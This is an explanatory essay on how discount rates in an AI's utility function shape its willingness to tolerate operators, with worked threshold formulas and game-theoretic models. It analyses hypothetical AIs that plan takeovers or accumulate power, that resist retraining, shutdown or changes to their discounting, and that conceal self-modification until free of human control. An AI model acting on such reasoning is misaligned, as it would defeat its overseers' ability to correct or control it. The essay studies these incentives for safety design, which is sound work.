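# Time discounting in an AI's utility function and its tolerance of human operators

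## How a discount rate weighs present costs against later benefits

Time discounting means giving a later reward less weight than the same reward now. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend. Computer scientists build it into AI agents, which are programs that choose one action after another to pursue a measurable goal. The discount rate sets how fast a reward's weight falls with delay. This rate affects how an agent behaves towards its operators, the people who instruct, check and correct it and can switch it off. The agent gives up something now by working under them, and any benefit may come much later.

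Suppose an agent must go through ten rounds of inspection before its operators give it better tools. It loses one unit of utility in each of those rounds, then gains three units per round once it has the tools. It could instead leave at the start and receive zero utility. Without discounting, the later gains outweigh the early losses, but an agent that discounts the future steeply enough would leave.

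### The discounted sum

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible on average. For AI agents the rule usually has a simple form. Time runs in steps, each step t brings a reward r_t (negative if the agent loses something), and the utility of the whole course is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Economists more often quote a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a higher rate means a lower factor. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent per step.

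The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount that Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. The designers of a machine, however, can build the formula in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give two reasons for doing so. Without discounting, an agent that might run forever could face infinite totals, and a discount setting gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Weights that fall by the same factor at every step also keep the agent time-consistent, meaning that it will still want to carry out the plans it made earlier. No other weighting based on delay alone can guarantee this.

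A discount factor γ is easier to interpret as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much as the same reward now. The half-life equals ln 2 / (−ln γ), which is about 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, a small change in it therefore changes the half-life greatly.

Another common measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Slantchev (2004) proves this in *Game Theory* by calling the sum z and subtracting γz, which is the same series without its first term, to get z − γz = 1. A reward of c on every step forever is therefore worth c/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.9 values one unit per step forever the same as ten units at once. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple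 Horizons* that rewards far beyond the horizon hardly influence an agent's choices.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. OpenAI (2018) trained a team of five neural networks, OpenAI Five, to play the video game Dota 2, and during one training run raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Both values are close to 1, but because the system acted about seven and a half times a second, the half-life rose only from 46 seconds to five minutes, in a game that lasts 45 minutes on average. That was still long enough for the networks to give up quick gains in gold for later control of the map.

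### What operators cost an agent

Operators can slow an agent down. Every pause for approval delays its later rewards, and each step of delay multiplies their weight by γ, so waiting lowers their present value even when the agent loses nothing else. Operators can also correct the agent by undoing an action or forbidding one that would have earned reward. If the agent's reward depends on their ratings, their disapproval lowers it too. Shutdown risk is the chance p on each step that the operators switch the agent off for good, after which it collects no reward. "Irritation" is shorthand for all these losses and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

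An agent can face such costs in two different situations. In the inspection case, the operators burden the agent, and it must decide whether to tolerate them. In the other, the agent displeases the operators now so that they will value it more later. For example, a coding agent that finds a fault in a program could patch it within the hour and earn immediate thanks. Or it could spend two weeks rebuilding the faulty part, drawing steady complaints, and earn better ratings afterwards because the program stops failing.

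In both situations, a series of losses comes before a series of gains, so a higher γ favours accepting the losses. This makes the agent under inspection easier to supervise, but it makes the coding agent more willing to go against its operators' wishes today to win their approval next month. The operators benefit if the coding agent has judged their interests correctly, but if it has not, its behaviour is a nuisance or worse.

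### The tolerance threshold

Write c for the cost per step, n for the number of costly steps and b for the benefit per step afterwards, and let leaving be worth zero. A benefit of b on every step forever would be worth b/(1 − γ) if it began at once. It begins n steps later, so its present worth is γ^n · b/(1 − γ). The costs form a stream that stops after n steps, and their present worth is c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). The agent tolerates its operators if the benefits exceed the costs:

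γ^n · b/(1 − γ) > c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels. Moving the remaining terms in γ^n to one side gives γ^n(b + c) > c, or

**γ^n > c/(b + c)**

For the ten inspections, c = 1, b = 3 and n = 10, so γ^10 must exceed 1/4 and γ must exceed about 0.871. Halving twice gives one quarter, so the ten steps must span less than two of the agent's half-lives, which means its half-life must be longer than five steps.

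| Discount factor | Half-life (steps) | Present worth of the costs | Present worth of the benefits | Net value of tolerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.46 | 1.61 | −2.85 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.51 | 10.46 | +3.95 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 9.56 | 271.31 | +261.75 |

The agent with γ = 0.8 would accept at most six rounds for the same tools. An agent that accepts all ten rounds at the start has no reason to quit partway through, since each round it completes leaves fewer to go.

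Equivalently, the half-life of the agent's discounting must exceed n / log₂(1 + b/c). Doubling the number of inspections doubles the half-life the agent needs, while raising the benefit fivefold, from 3 to 15, only halves it. Operators who want a fairly short-sighted agent to tolerate them therefore gain more from shortening the wait than from promising a larger benefit.

The example's result depends on assuming that the benefits last forever and that leaving is worth nothing. If the tools wore out after three steps, the agent would give up ten units to gain nine, and no discount factor would make that worth accepting. A capable agent that could do well alone would need more patience to accept the same treatment. If it could earn w per step without its operators, the threshold would rise to (c + w)/(b + c). With w = 1, the inspections are worth tolerating only above γ = 0.933, a half-life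 of ten steps instead of five.

The threshold also implies that a higher γ always favours tolerance, which is true when a block of costs comes before a block of benefits but not for every choice. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, proves that an agent with a higher discount factor can lose proportionally more from a delay than one with a lower factor. Suppose an agent will receive one unit now and another in 50 steps, and the operators postpone the later unit by ten steps. The total discounted value falls by 3.6 percent at γ = 0.99 but by only 0.3 percent at γ = 0.9, where the later unit already contributed little. Operators who repeatedly postpone a distant benefit can therefore impose a larger proportional loss on a more patient agent.

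Sometimes the operator cost is a gain the agent gives up. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can steal some resources now and make ten extra paperclips before its operators switch it off, or it can behave, win their trust, and a week later take over the world and turn the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. Without discounting, it behaves. With a discount rate of about 35 percent per hour, it steals. If each hour removes 35 percent of a reward's weight, the larger prize is worth only about 0.0002 of a paperclip now. The AI that doesn't discount clears the tolerance threshold by an enormous margin, but it behaves only so that it can take over a week later. Clearing the threshold therefore shows that an agent will bear the operator cost for now, but not what it will do with the benefits.

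### Three sources of discounting

So far γ has stood for a preference for sooner over later rewards. An agent whose utility function contains no such preference can still act as if later rewards count for less. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" for the preference itself and "time discounting" for any reason to give less weight to a future consequence, including uncertainty. They argue that economists obscured important distinctions by combining all these reasons into one number. Doing the same for an AI agent would cause a practical problem, because different sources of discounting respond to different interventions.

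One reason to discount a later benefit is the chance of not surviving to receive it. The economist John Rae noted in 1834 that people in safe occupations and healthy countries were frugal, while sailors and soldiers were "prodigals". The mathematics is the same as for time preference. In *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give two equivalent readings of a discount factor. Either the agent gives less weight to the long term, or it weighs the future fully but expects the game to end in any given round with a fixed probability. Fedus and colleagues show that, on the second reading, the discount factor γ is the probability of continuing at each step.

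An agent under operators can have both kinds at once. If they switch it off with probability p on each step, it is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. A reward at that point already carries the weight γ^t, so its expected weight is γ^t(1 − p)^t, or [γ(1 − p)]^t. The two sources multiply, and the agent chooses as if its discount factor were γ(1 − p). (A designer who picked γ to stand for the risk of shutdown in the first place should not then multiply by 1 − p as well, which would count the risk twice.)

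Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 faces the same ten inspections, but the operators have a 5 percent chance of switching it off at every step, before and after it gets the tools. Its combined factor is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is below the 0.871 it needs, so it leaves. It would also leave at any other shutdown risk above about 3.3 percent per step. If the 5 percent risk applied only during the inspections, the agent would stay, though by a narrow margin.

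While p stays fixed, this agent makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.855 and no risk of shutdown. Their choices can differ once the operators credibly promise not to switch them off. The promise raises the first agent's effective discount factor back to 0.9, at which it tolerates the inspections, but leaves the second agent's at 0.855. The agent at risk may also be able to change its shutdown risk itself, so besides tolerating the inspections or leaving, it can give up some utility to end the operators' control.

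Discounting can also come from poor foresight. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk suggested in 1889 that people undervalue the future because they picture it incompletely. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models this idea with agents who have no time preference but estimate future rewards from mental simulations, which are noisier for more distant rewards. Because the simulations are noisy, the agents sensibly shift their estimates towards the usual value of such rewards. On average, an estimate keeps only a fraction D(t) of the difference between the usual value and the true one. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise at one step divided by the variance of the rewards themselves.

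With α = 0.1, the fraction is one half at a delay of ten steps. If rewards of a given kind average zero, a benefit of 3 due in ten steps looks on average like 1.5, so the agent seems impatient. Poor foresight can also make a later reward look larger than it is. If such rewards average 1, a reward of 0.5 due in ten steps looks on average like 0.75, so an agent used to generous operators would overrate a mediocre promise. This is one way to distinguish poor foresight from a low γ, which shrinks every later reward towards zero.

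Short-sightedness caused by bad forecasts can also disappear, whereas a low γ stays where the designer set it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. In their model, the effect weakens as forecasts improve and vanishes with full information. If the better tools at the end of the ten inspections include a better forecasting model, the agent may become more patient even though γ hasn't changed.

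## The case for a short-sighted AI

Some people want designers to give an AI a low discount factor. They hope that such an AI will work for what its operators can give it today and see no point in long schemes against them. The drawback is that a short-sighted agent may not wait for later benefits. In the case of the ten inspections, an agent with γ = 0.8 leaves instead of waiting for its tools. Operators may find that acceptable, since they can reward an agent sooner more easily than they can detect a plot that takes years to develop.

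### Rewards that arrive at once

People will want things from their machines that they didn't think of when building them. Designers can't program those wishes in advance, so operators need some lasting influence over what the AI does. According to the incentive argument for short-sightedness, designers should make the AI care about something only people can provide, which might be as simple as praise, and make it discount that thing steeply.

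The steep discount matters in cases like the coding agent's, where the agent rebuilds a faulty program against its operators' wishes to get better ratings later. Suppose the agent loses one unit of approval a day for fourteen days during the rebuild, then gains one extra unit every day after that. Under the tolerance threshold, it starts the rebuild only if γ^14 > 1/2, which means its half-life is longer than fourteen days. With a half-life of one day, it does what its operators want now.

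A low discount rate also leads agents to save and invest, so in the long run patient agents hold most of the resources and their values shape most of the future. An AI that discounted the future more steeply than people do would spend its earnings and return to people to earn more, so market incentives would continue to influence it.

Operators of such an AI would have to compensate it promptly. If an inspection lowers the agent's utility by one unit, a reward of one unit in the same step offsets the loss. If the reward comes ten steps later, an agent with a half-life of five steps needs four units, and one with a half-life of a single step needs 1,024. Penalties are discounted at the same rate, so a penalty ten half-lives away deters the agent about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

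The steep discount rate is meant only for approval. If the AI also cares about human welfare, the incentive argument requires it to discount that welfare at the same rate as people do, because a mismatch would give it a bargaining advantage. If it discounted human welfare faster than people do, it could threaten them with a terrible future that it hardly minded itself. If it discounted human welfare more slowly, it could threaten to delay what they want now.

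Critics reply that power matters more than discount rates. Market incentives work only when both sides have something to trade, and a machine far more capable than its operators might soon own nearly everything. Reward and punishment have a similar weakness, because an AI that can seize the reward or disable the punishment doesn't have to earn approval. A short-sighted AI could do either as readily as a far-sighted one. On this view, a powerful machine will probably achieve its goals at any discount rate, so designers should work on those goals.

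Discounting affects how much power a short-sighted AI would try to accumulate, although the critics are right that it does not limit the means available to the AI. How much power the AI would seek depends on how fast power can grow.

### A hundred half-lives

A related proposal tries to prevent takeover directly, by giving the AI's discounting a much shorter half-life than a person's. For example, a paperclip-making AI might know that a ten-minute phone call would start a takeover scheme that would deliver an astronomical number of paperclips in six months. If the half-life is short enough, the AI values all of those paperclips less now than the few it could make in those ten minutes, so it doesn't make the call.

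How short the half-life must be depends on how many paperclips the AI could gain from a takeover. The whole Earth would yield 6 × 10²⁷, and allowing a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed brings the gain to about 10³⁰. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so a hundred halvings reduce it to about one paperclip. The AI will therefore not start a takeover that needs more than a hundred half-lives. This estimate fits the paperclip AI that stole resources at a discount rate of 35 percent per hour. Its half-life was about 1.6 hours, so the week it would have had to wait was 104 half-lives.

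The estimate is a special case of a more general condition. Let V be the size of the prize, q the chance of success, c what the agent gives up now to start the plan, and h its half-life. A plan that pays off after time T has a present worth of qV · 2^(−T/h), so the agent declines it if

**T > h · log₂(qV/c)**

With V = 10³⁰ and both q and c equal to 1, the logarithm is 99.7. The next table applies the condition to three half-lives and to the six-month scheme.

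| Half-life | Longest takeover worth starting | Present worth of 10³⁰ paperclips in six months |
|---|---|---|
| One second | About 100 seconds | Zero for any practical purpose |
| One day | About 100 days | 10⁻²⁵ |
| One year | About 100 years | 7 × 10²⁹ |

A half-life of a year is useless here, although it would make the AI more impatient than most human investors. A half-life of a day rules out the six-month scheme but permits a three-month takeover. Only the one-second AI has a wide safety margin, and even that depends on how fast an advanced AI could act.

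Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the prize, it moves by only twenty half-lives if the designers underestimate the prize by a factor of a million. For the same reason, low odds offer little protection. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of success would still start a takeover that needed fewer than eighty half-lives. No half-life protects against an unlimited prize. An AI that saw a tiny chance of sending paperclips back in time, or of creating a universe full of them, might still pursue it. Capping the utility function helps much more. If the agent can never value anything above ten paperclips, it declines every plan that requires it to give up one paperclip now and takes longer than 3.3 half-lives.

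The proposal is meant for test versions of an AI. Operators would lengthen the half-life as they came to trust the system, until the finished AI discounted roughly as people do and the protection was gone. Critics also doubt that designers who understood a system well enough to call it safe would learn much more by switching it on. It is also unclear how much useful work such a short-sighted AI could do.

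### A date after which nothing counts

A designer can give rewards zero weight after a set date instead of shrinking their weight gradually. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies this idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility function rewards truthful answers until that date and nothing afterwards.

Deceiving the operators takes time, because the oracle has to work out a strategy, start it, and wait for it to work. Suppose it needs a week to find a strategy that would succeed after sixty days, but its utility ends after thirty. The strategy would be useless to it, and it might even describe it to the operators if they rewarded the disclosure before day thirty. The essay therefore suggests that such an oracle could help to monitor other AIs.

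The advantage of a cut-off over a half-life is that it gives later rewards zero weight, so even an unlimited number of paperclips on day 31 gives the oracle no reason to take over. But paperclips made on day 29 count in full, so slightly underestimating how fast the oracle could take over could remove the whole protection. With a half-life, the same error would change the reward's weight only a little.

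The oracle must also know what time it is. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a built-in clock driven by a physical process that the AI cannot alter, perhaps radioactive decay, because an AI that could slow its own clock would give itself more time. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, suggest that an AI whose preferences depend on elapsed time might even travel near the speed of light or approach a black hole to change how much time passes for it.

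### A preference that is cheap to satisfy

A proposal from 2026 focuses on the resources needed to reward an AI, rather than on when the AI wants its rewards. Training may leave an AI with preferences its developers never intended, and some of these would take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score on the current task. If the developers refuse, the AI can get its score only by working around them. They could instead give it a high score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. A takeover would then offer the AI very little extra. Roughly speaking, it would attempt one only if it thought success was more likely than the developers keeping their promise.

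A short-sighted preference, such as one about the current task, is easy to satisfy partly because it ends when the task does. A wish to influence the AI systems that do important work in the future would be much harder to satisfy.

One reply to this proposal is that developers could choose the cheap preference themselves and let it reach further ahead. The example is an AI that wants a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. With t in years, its utility is

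∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) · [1 if the cube is on the desk at time t, otherwise 0] dt

The weight falls by 21 percent a year, so it halves every three years. If the cube never moves, the total is 1/0.231, or about 4.33, and half of that comes from the first three years. That period is meant to match how long the developers use the AI.

Suppose the developers guarantee the cube's place for three years, a successful takeover would secure it for ever, and a failed one would lose it at once. With a half-life of three years, the AI would get half the total value by cooperating, even if it expected nothing afterwards, so it would attempt a takeover only with more than a 50 percent chance of success. If it expected the developers to leave the cube there afterwards with probability r, the chance would have to exceed (1 + r)/2, which is 95 percent for r = 0.9. A shorter half-life puts more of the value inside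 the guaranteed period. With a half-life of one year, the first three years hold seven eighths of the value, and the required chance is 87.5 percent even for r = 0.

The developers would have to keep renewing the guarantee. After two years, the one remaining year would hold only 21 percent of the value still to come. An AI that expected nothing after that year would risk a takeover at any chance of success above 21 percent.

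A desire for cubes is easier to define than a desire for reward, and satisfying it doesn't interfere with the signals that developers use in training. But training may make an AI desire reward anyway, and strengthening that desire might be easier than adding a separate one for cubes.

Both versions have a further weakness if the AI has other aims. Suppose nine tenths of its motivation is a wish for reward and one tenth is a wish for long-term power. Once the developers have satisfied the wish for reward, the wish for power may drive most of what the AI does. Also, no promise is good enough for an AI that is nearly certain a takeover would succeed.

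### Free plans, late harm and growing power

The hundred-half-life estimate assumes that c, the number of paperclips the AI gives up to start a takeover, is about one. In the condition T > h · log₂(qV/c), the required delay grows without limit as c approaches zero. If the AI gives up only 10⁻³⁰ of a paperclip, the required delay doubles to about two hundred half-lives. If it gives up nothing, no delay is long enough, because any positive benefit makes the takeover worthwhile. The ten-minute phone call is unattractive only because it takes time away from making paperclips, and an AI with idle computing power could do both at once.

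A short-sighted AI may also do great harm without planning to. If it gets utility from throwing bricks and cares only about the next second, it will throw one even if the brick will hit someone two seconds later. Discounting shrinks later losses as much as later gains, so a hundred half-lives reduce either a prize or a catastrophe of 10³⁰ units to about one unit. An AI with a half-life of a day would accept a disaster of 10³⁰ units four months from now for one unit today. Its operators would have to penalise the action when the AI takes it, so they would need to recognise the danger before the harm appears.

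Power can also build up through a series of short plans. Suppose an AI's power P earns it P units of reward per step. In any step it can give up a fraction s of that reward to make its power grow by a fraction g. The cost is sP now. The benefit is gP on every later step, and its present worth is γgP/(1 − γ). The AI invests if

γg/(1 − γ) > s

The AI's power cancels, so the decision is the same for a weak AI and a strong one. Dividing by s and rearranging gives

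**g/s > (1 − γ)/γ**

The right-hand side is the discount rate ρ. An AI therefore builds up power if the growth it gets per unit of reward given up exceeds ρ. This threshold stays the same if the AI can reinvest later gains.

For γ = 0.9, ρ is about 11 percent per step. If increasing its power by 5 percent means giving up all the reward the AI would have earned in that step, g/s is 5 percent and the AI uses its power to earn reward instead. If the same growth means giving up a third of that reward, g/s is 15 percent and the AI increases its power. If it means giving up one percent, only an AI with γ below 1/6 would refuse. When the actions that earn reward also increase power without any loss of reward, power grows at every discount rate, even if the AI never looks beyond the next step.

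When investing takes all the AI's earnings, the AI invests if it can double its power in less than one half-life. An AI with a half-life of a day would have little reason to build factories, but it might copy itself onto idle machines if the copies doubled its power within hours.

Much of the dispute about market incentives depends on the same condition. An AI spends its earnings and keeps returning to its operators to earn more only if its best investment grows more slowly than its discount rate. If it finds one that grows faster, it saves like a patient agent, and the critics' worry that it will end up owning everything applies to the short-sighted AI too.

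### Would the agent remove its own short-sightedness?

An AI that wants results now will not make itself patient, because a patient version would sacrifice the results it wants. One objection is that a capable AI might notice that it keeps passing up enormous benefits and treat its discount rate as a defect to repair, much as a person might want to cure a weak will. This objection treats the discount rate as an obstacle to the AI's goals, but in a utility function it is part of the goal.

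In the ten-inspection example, an agent with γ = 0.8 would accept all ten rounds if it raised its discount factor to 0.99. At its current factor, it values accepting them at −2.85 and leaving at zero. It foresees this, so it keeps its factor at 0.8.

For the same reason, the agent might object if its operators wanted to lengthen its half-life, as the proposal for test versions requires, though it would care little about a change many half-lives away. People may also remove the short-sightedness without being asked, because a company whose AI ignores next year's profits has an obvious reason to switch to a more patient one.

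All this holds only if the agent is time-consistent. Exponential discounting, with weights γ^t, makes an agent time-consistent, but hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, generally does not. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose operators schedule an inspection for step 10 that will reduce the agent's utility by 3 units, and promise the agent a gain of 8 units at step 14. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent values this arrangement at 8/15 − 3/11, or about +0.26. At step 10, the loss is immediate and the gain is four steps away, so the value is 8/5 − 3 = −1.4.

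| Discounting | Value at step 0 | Value at step 10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, weight 1/(1 + t) | +0.26 | −1.4 | Accepts, then refuses |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.28 | Accepts both times |

The hyperbolic agent sincerely agrees to the inspection at step 0 and still agrees at step 8, but changes its mind at step 9, so operators can't rely on its earlier agreement. At step 0 the agent would give up as much as 0.26 units for a way to force its later self to comply, which gives it a motive to modify itself that the exponential agent lacks.

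### Which discount rules are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which discount rules avoid such reversals. Write d_t^k for the weight that an agent, deciding at step k, gives to a reward at step t, and number the steps from 1. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

**d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t ≥ k**

An agent's later weights must equal its original weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same positive number. This leaves its ranking of plans unchanged. If the ratio between two of the weights changes, there is always some pair of rewards for which the agent reverses its preference.

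In the inspection example, the hyperbolic agent at step 0 gives a unit at step 10 about 1.36 times the weight of a unit at step 14. At step 10, this ratio is 5. The gain is 2.67 times the loss, which lies between the two ratios, so the agent reverses its decision. The exponential agent's ratio is 2.44 at both times, so its decision does not change.

The characterisation also raises a problem for the incentive argument, which requires a steep discount for approval and a gentler one for human welfare. Both discounts are exponential, but no single multiplier fits both. Suppose the per-step discount factors are 0.8 for approval and 0.99 for welfare, and at step 10 the AI can give up one unit of approval to add half a unit of welfare. At step 0, the approval is worth 0.11 and the welfare 0.45, so the AI plans to make the trade. At step 10, they are worth 1 and 0.5, so it prefers to keep the approval.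 An AI with two rates would therefore have a reason to restrict its own later choices.

A cut-off at a fixed date is time-consistent, because the weights of all rewards before it stay equal. This favours the oracle whose utility ends on a set day, though after that day it has no reason to prefer one action to another. A cut-off that moves along with the agent is time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one and ignores everything later. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more, so it never collects the reward. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

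Lattimore and Hutter suggest that if the agent with the moving horizon knows about its problem, it could treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best move given what they will do. The game has more than one stable solution, because the agent could be ready to collect on either odd or even steps. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to choose a consistent rule from the start. The rule need not be perfect, since they also prove that small deviations, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

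The LessWrong essay *against discount rates* criticizes would-be AI designers who can't make their mathematics work over infinite time and settle for a moving horizon that "cuts out in a thousand years". A commenter on the essay describes an agent that gives full weight to the next year, half weight to the rest of the coming century, and no weight to anything later. If the agent can modify itself, it will want to measure these periods from the moment of modification instead of from the current moment, and a century after that change it would care about nothing.

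A hyperbolic agent that repairs itself changes in the opposite direction. In the repair Miller and Yampolskiy describe, the agent replaces weights of 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of steps since the modification. If the agent in the inspection example makes this change at step 0, then m is 10 when the inspection arrives. The arrangement is again worth 8/15 − 3/11, and the agent complies. But its half-life is now m + 1 steps, which grows from one step at the repair to 11 at the inspection and 1,001 after a thousand steps. A designer who chose hyperbolic discounting to make an AI short-sighted could end up with one that becomes more patient over time.

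### A warning and a test

Miller and Yampolskiy warn AI theorists against assuming that a rational AI would be time-consistent. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and coherent and it acts on them, and an agent can meet that standard and still disagree with its later self. Since most discount rules are time-inconsistent, an AI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent too. An AI that took its preferences from people might inherit their inconsistency.

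An AI with a time-inconsistent utility function might not repair it at once, and some of the alternatives are worse for its operators. The AI could reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the old plan. It could also wait to make the repair until it was free of human control, because an early repair would reveal that it could change its own goals. Miller and Yampolskiy therefore urge programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

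Inconsistency can also make an AI worse at its tasks. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) trained agents on 50 Atari video games under hyperbolic discounting. One agent reapplied the hyperbolic weights at every step, as in the earlier method of Fedus and colleagues, so its preferences kept shifting. The time-consistent agent kept the weights it had at the start of each game. It scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89 percent and a median of 18.14 percent.

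The time-consistent agent needs to know how far a game has progressed, and that knowledge alone could have helped it. Moghimi and colleagues therefore gave the step number to an inconsistent agent as well. The consistent agent still won in 33 games, but its median advantage shrank to 8.02 percent, so a good part of the original gap probably came from the extra information. The consistent agent also beat an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, by a median of 51.3 percent. That comparison is harder to interpret because the exponential agent did not receive the step number and learned to predict rewards for one discount factor instead of ten.

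The experiment had three training runs per game. It involved no operators, so it measures skill at games rather than obedience. Still, it gives developers a reason to remove inconsistency even if they care only about performance. If they do this as Moghimi and colleagues did, by holding a hyperbolic agent to its original weights, the agent will become more patient as the task goes on. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the discount factor for a single step is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 nine steps later. To keep the agent equally short-sighted throughout, developers would have to use exponential discounting.

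## The case for a patient AI that values future cooperation

A short-sighted AI has little to gain from a long plot against its operators, but it also has little reason to stay on good terms with them. If it can seize something valuable today, it will give little weight to the years of useful dealings it gives up. Some people therefore see patience as a safeguard. An AI that cares about the distant future will need computing power and maintenance for a long time, and as long as people are a good source of both, it would lose a lot by turning on them. On this view, designers should want the AI to look far ahead, and operators should offer it terms that it would not want to lose.

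### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the operators cooperate by giving the AI computing time for its own projects, and the AI cooperates by doing honest work for them. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R of 3 units. If both defect, each gets a payoff P of 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T of 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

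In a single round, the AI does better by defecting whatever the operators do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The operators face the same payoffs, so both sides defect and get 1 each. Patience makes no difference because there is no later round.

Now let the game repeat, and suppose the operators retaliate permanently. They cooperate until the AI defects once, then defect in every later round. An AI that always cooperates gets R per round forever, which is worth R/(1 − γ). An AI that defects gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

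R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP. Collecting the terms in γ gives γ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or

**γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the AI betrays, it gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later round. At γ = 0.5, the weights of all the later rounds add up to 1, so the gain and the losses balance. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 units and betraying is worth 14.

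A discount factor of 0.5 per round is a half-life of one round, and a round lasts as long as the operators take to notice a betrayal and respond. The AI therefore needs a half-life of a year if they audit it once a year, but only a day if they audit it daily.

The threshold rises if the operators forgive. If they retaliate for only one round, the AI gains 2 now and loses 2 later, so it defects at any γ below 1. With two rounds of retaliation the threshold is about 0.62, and with three it is 0.54, close to the figure for permanent retaliation.

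Cooperation also needs an uncertain end. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't secure cooperation in the last, so neither side has a reason to cooperate there either, and so on back to the first round. An AI that knows when it will be replaced is in this position whatever its discount factor. A constant risk of ending harms cooperation much less because, like the shutdown risk p, it only multiplies γ by 1 − p. At γ = 0.9, the AI would still cooperate even if each round had a 40 percent chance of being the last.

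### A game that ends with the first attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*. They consider AIs that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, can plan strategically, and have goals that differ somewhat from ours. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer would want to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of the developer's goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the first AI would want to prevent this.

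Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a single game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. If both sides ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

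These payoffs are a thousand times those of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the threshold would again be 0.5 if the game could repeat. It can't, because each side has good reason to make its attack permanent: a half-beaten opponent might recover and strike back. Both sides therefore attack, however patient they are.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a legal right not to be deleted or retrained. People could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, but the AI would now get 1,500 by obeying, and people would get 3,500. The AI would obey because fighting back would get it only 1,000, and people would choose to make it work because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000.

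That peace is fragile. If an unopposed attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with at most 2,999, so they would do better to ignore it, and the AI would then do best by attacking. The AI also has reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that leaves them worse off.

### Breaking the conflict into small trades

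Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then agree to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, such a deal is a prisoner's dilemma, because either side can take what the other delivers and give nothing back. Each side gets 3 if both honour the deal and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A court that awards damages reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, so both sides prefer to honour the deal.

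The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue. The small contracts are meant to keep the peace indirectly, since each trade leaves both sides able to trade again, whereas an attack brings 5,000 units once and ends the game. At 3 units per trade, the total from trading passes 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

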